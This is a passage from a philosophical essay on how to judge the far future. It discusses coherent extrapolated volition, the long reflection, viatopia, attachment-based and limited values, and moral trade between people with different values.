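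The predictions can be unreliable in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, but Carlsmith's galaxy Joe, with his tiny flowing mirrors, would be very hard to explain to the present Carlsmith.

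The machine then looks for coherence, meaning wishes that many people hold strongly and clearly and that few people strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could therefore outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one would count each person's wish in proportion to its strength. If the 60% hold their wish with strength 1 and the 10% hold theirs with strength 8, the totals are 60 and 80. Such a rule protects minorities who care deeply about something, but it also favours fanatics, whose wishes are strong and free of doubt, unless learning more would weaken their fanaticism.

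Yudkowsky would require much more agreement for the machine to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If nearly everyone would be horrified on reflection by a universe of torture, the machine would prevent it. If half of humanity favoured hedonium and half the solar future, it would build neither and leave both open. If the predictions were too chaotic to use, it would shut down or call its programmers.

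Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky changed his mind about where these rules belonged. He decided that the machine should first work out what process people would want on reflection, then replace itself with that process. A built-in requirement of compromise could make this harder, since people would have to compromise even on how to abolish it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the task as finding the new code with the most coherent support among the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species.

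This proposal depends on people's wishes cohering. Yudkowsky suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, while wishes based on love for everyone add up. His examples are the mutual hatred of Israelis and Palestinians, and the love that Gandhi and Martin Luther King had for everyone. But people can hate the same small minority, or be indifferent to the same animals, and those attitudes add up too. More knowledge might end a hatred based on false beliefs, but it might do little about indifference.

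### Who counts

Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and give the programmers no extra influence. He defends this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building such a machine and sincerely fear making a mistake. It would be useless for either side to tell the other to adopt its values. But each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions and consult the whole world, so he follows that advice himself. It is good advice for people who think they may be wrong, but a programmer who is certain of being right has no reason to take it.

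Chimpanzees would have no say at first, although the people consulted could choose to include them later. Infants are a harder case because, as Yudkowsky points out, a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human. A machine that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn the infant into something very strange. This is one reason he wants to start with a collective process rather than one that grants each person's wishes separately. Another is that a collective process could later decide to let everyone go their own way, while separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules that govern how they interact.

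Yudkowsky also considers that only 20% of people might care about fairness on reflection. The other 80% might approve a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would not harm any of the voters, so selfish voters would have no reason to oppose it. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal doesn't exclude this. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the machine because he thinks that would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

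Yudkowsky allows for a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the machine. The programmers could then try another reasonable way of asking what humanity wants, but he would allow them only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A Last Judge could also stop a good outcome. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

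Voters have some protection from one another because each can vote for their own interests, but anyone without a vote depends on the voters' sympathy, as chickens do now. Including every being that matters from the start would solve this, but someone would first have to decide which beings matter. There may also be no fact about what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster.

### The long reflection

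The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill propose that people do the reflecting themselves, over a long period. In Ord's version, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is very low. It then works out what is valuable, and only afterwards tries to realise its potential. During this "long reflection" people would avoid irreversible choices such as settling the galaxies. Ord has suggested that it might take centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes a description in which MacAskill imagines people with far greater intelligence and technology than ours spending tens of thousands of years without moving to the stars.

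The case for waiting is that an irreversible mistake could be enormous, while the delay might lose very little. If the galaxies stay usable for a billion years, waiting ten thousand years uses one hundred-thousandth of that time. If waiting were safe and reflection improved what people did with the galaxies by even 1%, the gain would be about a thousand times the loss.

A realist can treat the long reflection as a search for the truth about value, while an antirealist can treat its conclusions as the standard of value. The antirealist then has to explain why this particular reflection should set the standard, since a society that debated the same questions in a different order might have reached different conclusions.

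Ord and MacAskill don't specify a rule for combining people's values. In a reply to Wei Dai's forum post *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has already led to great moral improvement. He thinks people could do better than leaving this process entirely alone, but he is wary of formalising it because it might then get stuck.

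Dai doubts that time is what people mainly lack. He thinks we are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, care too much about status, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments. Another thousand years of thought by people with these flaws might only make them more confident. Ord largely agrees and would count correcting these flaws as part of the long reflection.

Ord's book and Dai seem to disagree about the order of events. The book puts security before reflection, but Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has done much of that reflection and largely corrected itself, because even with every other danger gone, people might stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence or settle permanently on a mistake.

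### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill presents the long reflection as one version of viatopia, a stage from which society is likely to go on to a future close to the best possible, even if nobody knows yet what such a future would be like. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life. Even before she chooses a career, she can see that a good education will keep her options open.

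Utopians, by contrast, choose an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill observes that many past utopias look dystopian today and expects that ours would look just as bad to our descendants. He also rejects protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because he thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and become wiser first.

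MacAskill describes a viatopia using John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and wealth. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill would add conditions that help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time.

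Nora and her brother could both work towards such a society without agreeing about hedonium. Viatopia is therefore an answer to the question of what to aim at now. It can't replace a standard of value, because nobody can tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future without some idea of what makes a future good. Its conditions may also favour some futures over others. A society with free debate might never unite behind hedonium, so a committed hedonist with the power to act today might think it a mistake to keep options open. MacAskill would presumably reply that earlier utopians were just as confident as she is.

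### What a pause would require

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) objects that a long pause would require something like a world government. In excerpts quoted in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, Hanson, an economist, argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many people's small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war. He also argues that people would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, perhaps forever.

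Another participant in the discussion gives the example of ageing. If scientists could stop it within a century, a government running a long reflection might have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 until philosophers had decided whether an ageless society was a good idea. It is hard to imagine people obeying such a ban for a thousand years.

One defender answers that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as they are reversible in principle and a commitment to seeking the truth guides society in the long run. Another participant replies that if it doesn't matter how hard a change is to reverse, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. Others say that the alternatives are worse, because competition and new technology could destroy humanity or leave a future with little that people now value. Hanson,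 however, would prefer an unregulated society of emulated human brains, which he has described in detail, to an eternal long reflection.

Hanson makes a strong case against banning all lasting change, but he accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A ban on sending self-copying machines to other galaxies, for example, would need much less control than a ban on new medicines and new ways of living. But ordinary change would continue to alter people's values during the pause, so the people who eventually decided about the galaxies might care about very different things.

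Even the first stage may need drastic measures. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single dominant power. But creating either is the kind of momentous decision that people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected.

### The liberal objection

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for the far future. They call the long reflection and viatopia "faint-hearted" liberalism because both sound liberal in the abstract but could be illiberal in practice.

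They point out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. Growth on that scale brings radical change, so a society that wanted to spend 200 years preparing for such change would first have to prevent it. If the long reflection instead means the open debate that liberal societies already have, they aren't sure what its supporters are proposing. A society could also give the task to a superintelligent machine, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. But the process is illiberal if people have to obey the machine's conclusions, and if the machine can only argue for them in public, it may fail to persuade anyone.

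The argument about growth applies mainly to the first few centuries. At 3% a year, an economy would grow by a factor of about 10¹²⁸ in ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth would almost certainly have to stop long before a ten-thousand-year reflection ended, even if nobody forbade it. Ord's position is also close to the second possibility, since he wants to continue a process that already exists, but he adds restraint about a few irreversible steps.

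Liberal institutions may not provide that restraint. Goldstein and Salib rightly say that voters needn't know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Voters can do this after a bad tax, but if a government converted the inhabited galaxies into hedonium, no voters would be left to remove it. Democracies can protect some decisions with constitutional rules, which could include one against settling distant galaxies too early.

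Goldstein and Salib argue against viatopia using MacAskill's more formal definition, which counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals who could try to seize power and create such a society, with a 20% chance of success. If failure is worth nothing, the plan's expected value is 20% of 50%, or 10% of the maximum. A liberal strategy would certainly produce a society worth 45% of the maximum. The liberal strategy is much better, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. This is a good reason not to choose the plan most likely to reach the threshold. But someone can use the threshold to describe a good society and still choose the plan with the higher expected value, so the example doesn't count against viatopia itself.

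Their own view also relies on a standard of value. They say markets promote welfare even when people are selfish, but by welfare they mean the satisfaction of preferences. They acknowledge that if pleasure, art or friendship is good whether or not people want it, an efficient market could produce a poor future, and permanently fixed values would be more worrying. People who doubt that getting what they want is always good therefore have a reason to want more moral reflection than markets require.

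### Is any process neutral?

Even people who reject a planned reflection may have to decide how much of the future to leave to others. Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, expects that the developers of the first very powerful AI will have to act drastically to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks they should then hand the question of how to shape the universe to a process that allows moral growth, rather than impose their own values. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago, and he thinks the same is true of any society today.

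Soares also argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present values, because they would lose the chance to correct them. He says it shouldn't matter who the developers are if they do the job properly. He guesses that extrapolating his own volition would lead to much the same future as extrapolating humanity's, because his idealised self would probably choose to consult everyone.

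A commenter on his post objects that "there is no neutral procedure." People's values could develop in many ways, and anyone who picks one relies on their own values. For example, a designer has to decide whether the extrapolated people should encounter extreme experiences that might transform them. The commenter doesn't think this is a disaster, because some processes are much better than others and people can choose a good one as long as they admit that they are choosing.

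A defender of Soares replies that people can be mistaken about morality the way they can be mistaken about the rules of chess. He expects people to agree on reflection that slavery is wrong, and thinks it matters much less if they still disagree about chocolate and vanilla, because individuals can live differently. But hedonium is a harder case than either, because one person's use of a galaxy prevents another's, and there is much less reason to expect agreement about hedonium than about slavery.

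The commenter is right that no process is neutral, and Yudkowsky had already conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But a process can still be fair. If two children share a cake by having one cut and the other choose, the rule favours equal slices, and neither child has much to complain about. A process that gives the programmers no special weight, and that people with opposed values could recommend to each other, is fairer than one that makes Soares or anyone else a dictator. Nora might accept such a process even if she expected it to reject the future she would choose on reflection. She might already know, without a thousand years of thought, that she cares about treating other people fairly or about living in peace with her brother.

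## One's own limited values: judging the future by what one already cares about

Someone could judge the whole long-run future by what they already care about. Suppose Ruth loves her children, speaks a language with few speakers left, and lives beside some woods she has walked in since childhood. To her, a future is good if her family does well, people still speak her language and the woods are still standing. She doesn't claim that these things are good in themselves, or that she would still care about them after a thousand years of reflection, but she does care about them now.

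Ruth can judge the long-run future without relying on moral facts or an idealising process. But she has to explain why anyone should judge something so large by such small concerns, and what happens to everyone those concerns leave out.

### Limits of amount, place, time and kind

Some of Ruth's wants are limited in amount, such as her wish for a comfortable house. Her love of the woods is limited in place, because identical woods in another galaxy would be no substitute. The online essay *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of believers who care about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges and would not accept a simulated version. Ruth's concern may also be limited in time, if she cares about the next hundred years but has no view about the year one million. And it is limited to one kind of being if she cares about humans but not about digital minds, however happy they are.

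A value can be limited in the resources it needs at any one time without being limited in how long it needs them. *Stratified Utopia* considers giving the whole universe to people with modest values for a million years, then converting everything, including the Earth, to more exotic uses. It rejects this plan because people with modest values may still care about descendants born after the deadline. Ruth might likewise want people to speak her language for as long as there are people, which would take very few resources at any one time.

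Another online essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, calls a way of valuing futures "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best feasible one, and "fussy" if it doesn't. Ruth's values are easygoing about other galaxies but fussy about one patch of woodland.

### The arithmetic of having enough

A simple function shows how a limit of amount works. Let x be the resources devoted to Ruth's concerns, and let the value she gets from them be

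v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

where e is about 2.718 and 1 is the most value she could ever get. The constant k determines how quickly she has enough. The first k units bring her 63% of the possible value, and each further k units close 63% of the gap that remains. Suppose that there are 1,000 units in total and that k is 1. The table compares Ruth with somebody whose value is linear.

| Units received | Share of possible value for Ruth | Share of possible value for a linear value |
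|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 500 | almost exactly 100% | 50% |

If Ruth has 500 units and gives up 495 of them, she loses less than 1% of the value she could have. Someone who values resources linearly and receives those units gains almost half of everything they could want. So Ruth has good reason to give up nearly all her resources for even a small benefit in return.

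She also has little reason to gamble. She would swap a guaranteed 5 units for a gamble on all 1,000 only if the chance of winning were above 99.3%, whereas someone with linear values would accept any chance above 0.5%.

Whether a small share of the resources can satisfy a value depends on how k compares with the total. If k were 1,000, the first 5 units would bring Ruth only 0.5% of the value she could ever get, and she would want more almost as keenly as somebody with a linear value. The number of people also matters. If two hundred people had separate concerns like Ruth's and each needed 5 units, they would use up all 1,000. Shared concerns need fewer resources, because the same woods can satisfy everyone who loves them. There is also a lot of room in space, since ten billion people could have a galaxy each and leave half of the 20 billion accessible galaxies for other uses.

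### Attachment as a reason to care about the future

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that our existing attachments give us reasons to care about what happens even after our grandchildren die. He thinks we have reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity to want later generations to survive and flourish.

Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself, which makes the thought of its extinction painful. Reasons of interest arise because our own lives depend on there being people after us. Scheffler conjectures that many things would matter less to us if we stopped believing that humanity would outlive us (Cholbi 2015, *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*). Someone compiling a dictionary of her language, for example, may see little point in finishing it if nobody will be alive to use it. Reasons of value arise because valuing something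 usually includes wanting it to last. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later generations need us to leave them a habitable world, and we need them to carry on what we have started.

Scheffler distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it is valuable. Ruth may believe an antique rug in a shop is as fine as the one her family has owned for generations. But she values only her family's rug, so she has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for the other. She can't be attached in the same way to things that don't exist yet, such as friends she hasn't met. Scheffler concludes that favouring what already exists is part of valuing anything, and isn't an irrational bias towards the status quo.

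Scheffler calls this a conservative disposition, borrowing from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose we could destroy something worth 5 units of value to make something worth 10. Somebody who only wants to maximise value would consider this as good as adding something worth 5 without destroying anything. Cohen thinks we have some reason to keep the original even if replacing it would produce more value. The hedonium future replaces everything that anyone is attached to, so Cohen's view gives us a reason to resist it that doesn't depend on how much pleasure it contains. Scheffler accepts that stronger reasons can outweigh attachments, and he doesn't oppose change. Humanity has always invented new ways of living, so someone who wants humanity to continue should expect it to invent more.

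The philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that reasons of interest would be grotesque if they were merely self-interested. The happiness of quadrillions of people might be at stake, and a man would be protecting it to feel better about his own life. Scheffler replies that future people matter to us in their own right, not only because we have an interest in their survival. Greaves answers that, in that case, reasons of interest add nothing to reasons of love and value. Ruth can accept this, because her love of her family and her language gives her enough reason to care about the future.

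Greaves also objects that Scheffler describes what people care about without showing that they ought to care. This objection matters less for Ruth, who never claimed that everyone ought to share her concerns. But she has little to offer someone who has no such attachments and asks why the future should matter to him.

Cholbi argues that people can hope for humanity's survival without being conservative in Scheffler's sense. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value could be distressed about the last generation because its members would watch their projects fail, grieve for one another and lose the good years they might have had. And if later generations could survive only with lives barely worth living, we would have to weigh their misery before deciding to continue the species. Both points are sound, so a wish for humanity to survive is weak evidence of a conservative outlook,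 though such an outlook may still support the wish.

Scheffler's reasons favour a long future much more clearly than a large one. Successive generations living around one star could preserve nearly everything Ruth is attached to.

### Personal projects and distant strangers

A critic may say that Ruth should set her attachments aside whenever she could do more good elsewhere. In 1973 Bernard Williams gave the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, a keener scientist will take it and push the research further. Utilitarianism seems to imply that George should accept. Williams thought this advice attacked George's integrity, because it treated the convictions that guide his life as just one more item in the utilitarian calculation.

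Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, develops a related argument about people in the far future. He doesn't think time matters in itself. If the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anybody noticing, a woman would have no less reason to buy her partner a present for the next morning. Treating time as important in itself also has extreme results. If each year's interests counted for 0.01% less than those of the year before, our interests would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people living a million years from now.

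Kinship doesn't solve the problem either. Our distant descendants are at least as closely related to us as strangers alive today, who matter a good deal. Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than about these strangers.

One of his reasons is authenticity. He describes Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't understand the philosophy. Something is wrong with organising her life around a value she can't appreciate. In a million years people may enjoy "schmusic", an art made by moving magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. Nobody today can appreciate it, and we probably can't imagine most of what people will value by then. We can promote their good only de dicto, as whatever turns out to be good for them. By contrast, someone who gives to Oxfam doesn't know whom the money will help, but she understands the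 friendships and achievements it may make possible.

Riedener's other reason concerns meaning. In his example, Egan donates to a sperm bank, and Djamila uses the donation to have a daughter, Imani, whom she raises alone with great care. Imani has a very good life, and Egan says it gives his own life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's. Riedener disagrees, because Imani's virtues and friendships express Djamila's character and choices, while Egan's contribution was largely accidental. Anyone who tries to benefit people a million years from now is in a position like Egan's.

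This may sound self-indulgent, as if helping others were a way of improving one's own life. Riedener replies with the example of Kaya, an Eritrean politician with a talent for improving schools. She could do slightly more good by becoming a consultant and donating to help farm animals in China. If she stays in politics, she may be thinking about Eritrean children rather than her own authenticity, and her choice may well be admirable.

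The argument works only if things other than pleasure and satisfied desires also make people's lives good. If only pleasure mattered, we could understand the good of people in any century, and authenticity would give us no reason to care less about hedonium. The argument also assumes that future lives will be very different from ours. Even with both assumptions, Riedener thinks people should do much more for the far future than they do now. He also allows that helping our contemporaries may produce less good overall, so his argument supports Ruth's view of what to aim at but not her ranking of futures.

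### How much the far future can demand

Without some limit, the far future could take over a person's life. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen illustrates this with a model that economists use to work out how much each generation should save. Let r be the return on savings, δ the chance of extinction in each period, and η a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. To maximise total wellbeing over time, people should save a share of output of about

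(r − δ) / (η × r)

With a return of 4%, an extinction risk of 0.1% and η equal to 1, the share is 97.5%. Raising η to 2 halves the share but increases the demands within a generation. Someone who spends $36,000 a year would then have to give up as much as half of it to spare someone living on $360 a 1% loss.

Defenders of utilitarianism, including Elizabeth Ashford and Peter Railton, have said that it is so demanding only because the world is in such a bad state. But Mogensen points out that nobody in the savings model is poor compared with anyone else in their generation. The demand comes from how much good savings can do as they grow. Asking each person for only a fair share of the effort wouldn't help either, because every generation in the model is already assumed to do its part.

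An older proposal of Scheffler's would let each person give her own interests extra weight. In its simplest form, she would be required to maximise

her own wellbeing + (everyone else's wellbeing) / w

where w is the weight, a number greater than 1. But suppose that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives. To escape a duty to die for a slightly larger reduction, a woman would have to value her life more than a hundred million times as highly as a stranger's.

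If future people might settle space or run minds on computers, w may have to exceed 10²⁰. She would then have no duty to accept even a one-in-a-hundred-billion risk of death to save a billion people for certain, a conclusion Mogensen finds incredible.

A discount rate and Scheffler's weight both reduce how much the interests of others count by a fixed proportion, so a large enough population can make up for the reduction. Ruth's function instead has a ceiling. If the wellbeing of all distant future strangers could never count for more than a tenth as much as her children's, adding more strangers would not change what she should do.

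But if Ruth applied this ceiling to people alive today, she could justify letting a billion of them die to protect her children from a small risk, which is just as hard to believe. She needs a reason to treat the far future differently. Riedener offers one, since he thinks a chance to save quadrillions of our contemporaries directly would outweigh almost anything else in our lives. He also sees that no fixed discount will give the result he wants, and concludes that contemporaries sometimes take priority however many future people are at stake, though he doesn't say exactly when.

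### Is it a mistake to ignore scale?

Ignoring scale is a mistake only if what a person cares about grows with the numbers. Suppose Ruth would pay as much to rescue 2,000 seabirds from an oil spill as to rescue 200,000. If she wants to prevent each bird's suffering, she has made a mistake by her own values, probably because she can't picture so many birds. But if she wants her coast to have seabirds, and 2,000 are enough for a healthy colony, she has made no mistake.

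*Stratified Utopia* suggests testing whether a value is limited by imagining that the universe is ten times larger than we thought. Somebody who values parties at the weekend wouldn't value them more on learning this, which suggests that the value is limited. The test is at best suggestive, as the essay recognises, because people think about the size of the universe in the abstract and might react differently if somebody actually offered them a galaxy.

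Impartial people may also doubt that value always grows in proportion to quantity. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes Saturationism, a view of MacAskill's on which the first lives of a given kind add a great deal of value and further lives like them add less. The essay criticises him for treating value as something we could map and calculate. It argues that people discover what is worth caring about by living. Ruth might agree, since she learned to love her woods by walking in them. But Saturationism is less modest than her position, because if there are enormously many kinds of valuable life, a future that included them all might need far more than one solar system.

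A ceiling on how much suffering matters is much harder to defend. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that each extra person's agony is just as bad as the last, however many others are in agony. It would be strange to tell a tortured man that his pain hardly counts because a billion others are already in pain. If Ruth agrees, at least one of her concerns is unlimited, and she can be indifferent to the distant galaxies only if nobody will fill them with suffering.

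### Will limited wants stay limited?

If Ruth wants to be richer than her neighbour, no fixed amount will be enough, because if he acquires ten galaxies, she will want eleven. *Stratified Utopia* gives two reasons why such rivalry might not spread across the universe. People show off with expensive things rather than large ones, and land on Earth may cost far more than the same amount of matter in a distant galaxy. Rivals also waste resources when each matches the other's gains, so both would benefit from an agreement to stop. The first reason seems weaker, because someone who already owns all the land she can buy on Earth may start competing over galaxies. The second depends on every serious rival joining the agreement.

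Even without rivals, great wealth could shift Ruth's spending towards wants that never run out, just as it can favour generous wants over selfish ones. Suppose that she has a faint wish to build monuments to her family, and that she could never have too many. She divides her 1,000 units between x for her ordinary concerns and y for monuments, and her total value is

1 − e^(−x) + y/1,000

After about 7 units, the monuments are worth more to her, so she would spend the other 993 on them. They would provide about half of all the value in her life, so giving up 995 units would no longer be a small sacrifice.

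Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain could matter a great deal. If people bargained before they were rich, goods they would soon have enough of might satisfy most of their wants. Once they had plenty of those goods, they would bargain over wants that are much harder to satisfy.

Reflection could have a similar effect. Ruth might learn enough physics to stop thinking of "here" and "now" as special, or make friends with digital minds and start caring about others like them. Forethought thinks that reflection with help from superintelligent machines might make linear values much more common. Ruth can refuse to reflect in ways that would weaken her love for her family without breaking any rule of her own, because she never promised to follow her idealised values. But if she does reflect and comes to want more, she can't call the change a mistake just because it makes her harder to satisfy.

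She might also create the problem by telling a powerful AI to make her as much money as possible. It could then compete for distant galaxies on her behalf, even though she had no use for them. If competition goes on long enough, people with patient and expansive aims may come to control most of the resources, including the share that would have satisfied her. The position is therefore safest if people settle early who gets what, or if people with limited values choose to protect them from change.

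### Those whom limited values leave out

Ruth's attachments give her no guidance about most of the beings who will ever live. Tay-Sachs disease, which kills infants after severe suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. Mogensen calculates that at this rate a future population of 10¹⁶ would include more than 30 billion such children. If Ruth considered only her family, her language and her woods, she would judge a future with these children to be no worse than one without them.

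Ruth can partly reply that any large change to the course of history will also change who is born. If she doesn't help bring about a splendid future, the people living in a mediocre one can't complain that she made them worse off, because they would not have existed in the splendid one. But Mogensen observes that this reply fails for people whose lives are so bad that they aren't worth living. The reply therefore allows Ruth to ignore how good the distant future could be, but not how much misery it contains.

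The position also gives no grounds for condemning a cruel attachment, such as a slaveholder's love of his plantation or a farming family's love of a tradition that makes their animals miserable.

Scheffler's view is more defensible here because he doesn't treat attachments as our only reasons. Ruth can let her attachments determine what she hopes for, while accepting duties to outsiders that limit how she pursues it. Once she has 5 units, another 5 would bring her less than 1% of the value she could get, so she could use them to protect strangers from misery and lose little that she loves. When resources are plentiful, her limited values are therefore a poor excuse for neglecting outsiders.

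### Keeping the small share

Giving up 995 units makes sense for Ruth only if she can count on keeping the other 5. Someone who values units linearly and holds the other 995 would gain another 0.5% by taking her 5, while Ruth would lose almost everything. *Stratified Utopia* points out that promises made today may not bind people in the far future, and that it isn't clear whether defending territory in space will be easier than conquering it.

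The further into the future Ruth's concerns extend, the more reliable the guarantee has to be. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone breaks it. If she cares only about the next century, the guarantee has a 99.99% chance of lasting long enough. If she wants people to speak her language for a million years, the chance is only 37%.

She could also ask for more than she needs. With 10 units she could lose half and still have 99.3% of the value she wants, and the extra 5 would leave a person with a linear value only 0.5% worse off. But this reserve can't protect the woods, because no other woods would replace them.

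## How trade can give different values most of what they want

Ruth would happily trade distant galaxies for a secure home, but she needs a partner who cares more about galaxies than about her woods. He doesn't have to share her values, and if he did, he would want the same things she does.

### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends who want to improve the world in different ways. Victoria is a vegetarian because she hates the suffering that the meat industry causes. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to charities for the poor. Paul loses a little convenience, but several hundred dollars a year go to people he cares about. Victoria, who already gave such charities about $100 a year, roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest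 extra cost.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Neither party has to persuade the other of anything. If the directors of two charities swap a car for a redesigned website, both may think the world is better for it, but this isn't moral trade, because the exchange was made possible by their different needs. Only one side's motive has to be moral. For example, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong could pay a stranger to stop eating it, and the stranger could agree just for the money.

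People who want opposite things can also trade if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. They both think well of the charity Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead.

The trade still works if each of them thinks their own side spends money twice as well as the other. Rebecca then values the two $1,000 gifts together as much as a single $500 gift to gun rights, and Christopher values them as much as $500 to gun control. Each should prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still give the other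 $9,000 to gun control.

Americans have tried something similar with votes. In the 2000 presidential election, some people in safe states preferred Al Gore to Ralph Nader, some in swing states preferred Nader to Gore, and both groups liked George W. Bush least. Websites such as Nader Trader matched them so that each could vote for the other's favourite. Gore gained a vote where it might help him win, and Nader lost nothing, because votes from any state counted towards the 5% of the national vote he needed for federal funding. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to cancel Republican donations against Democratic ones and send the money to charity. It closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

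### What a trade requires

Ord represents each option by two numbers, one for how good it is on each party's view. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. A neutral onlooker would hope for a Pareto optimal deal, but parties who are free to refuse will each reject any deal they consider worse than the default, which is what would happen without a deal.

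Sometimes every simple option fails this test. Suppose two people could spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects, which each values at 5. If they worked together on one project, its owner would value the result at 10 and the other person at 4. Neither will agree to join the other's project, but they could toss a coin to choose one, which is worth 7 to each on average. They could also alternate between the projects each week, or one could help with the other's project in return for a donation to a cause she values.

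They also have to trust each other, in two ways. The first is factual trust, which is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Paul can ask to see Victoria's receipts, and each could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. Promises are worth more from someone who thinks breaking them is forbidden. Ord notes that most consequentialists would think it right to break a deal if nobody could enforce it and their reputation wouldn't suffer.

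Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know. Ord thinks contracts can't help with this, and that the problem is smallest in short agreements between people who know each other's character.

The same problem could weaken Ruth's bargaining position. If she offers to leave the distant galaxies alone, a potential partner may reply that she would never have used them. She can bargain much better if others recognise some of those galaxies as hers, because she can then keep them or offer them to somebody else.

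A trade that pleases both parties can still be bad for everyone else. Ord thinks that if people of all moral views take part, the good effects on outsiders will probably outweigh the bad ones. He also argues that if there is a correct moral view, most people's views are probably close enough to it for trade to help. That is plausible for poverty and illness, but much less plausible for the use of distant galaxies, where moral views differ far more.

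Trade may also reward bad behaviour. A man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping that someone will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this could make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. But each vegetarian might correctly think that her own offer helps, even if all the offers together encourage more people to eat meat.

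### Differences that create gains

Forethought expects different groups to have reasons to trade even when technology has advanced as far as it can. They may care about different locations, as in Ruth's case, or want different kinds of resource. One group might want rocky planets warm enough to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.

They may also differ about timing. Suppose one group values each year's resources 3% less than the previous year's, and the same amount is available every year. The first century then holds about 95% of the value it sees in the whole future. Another group values every year equally and expects to last a billion years, so giving up the first century would lose it only one ten-millionth of the value it sees.

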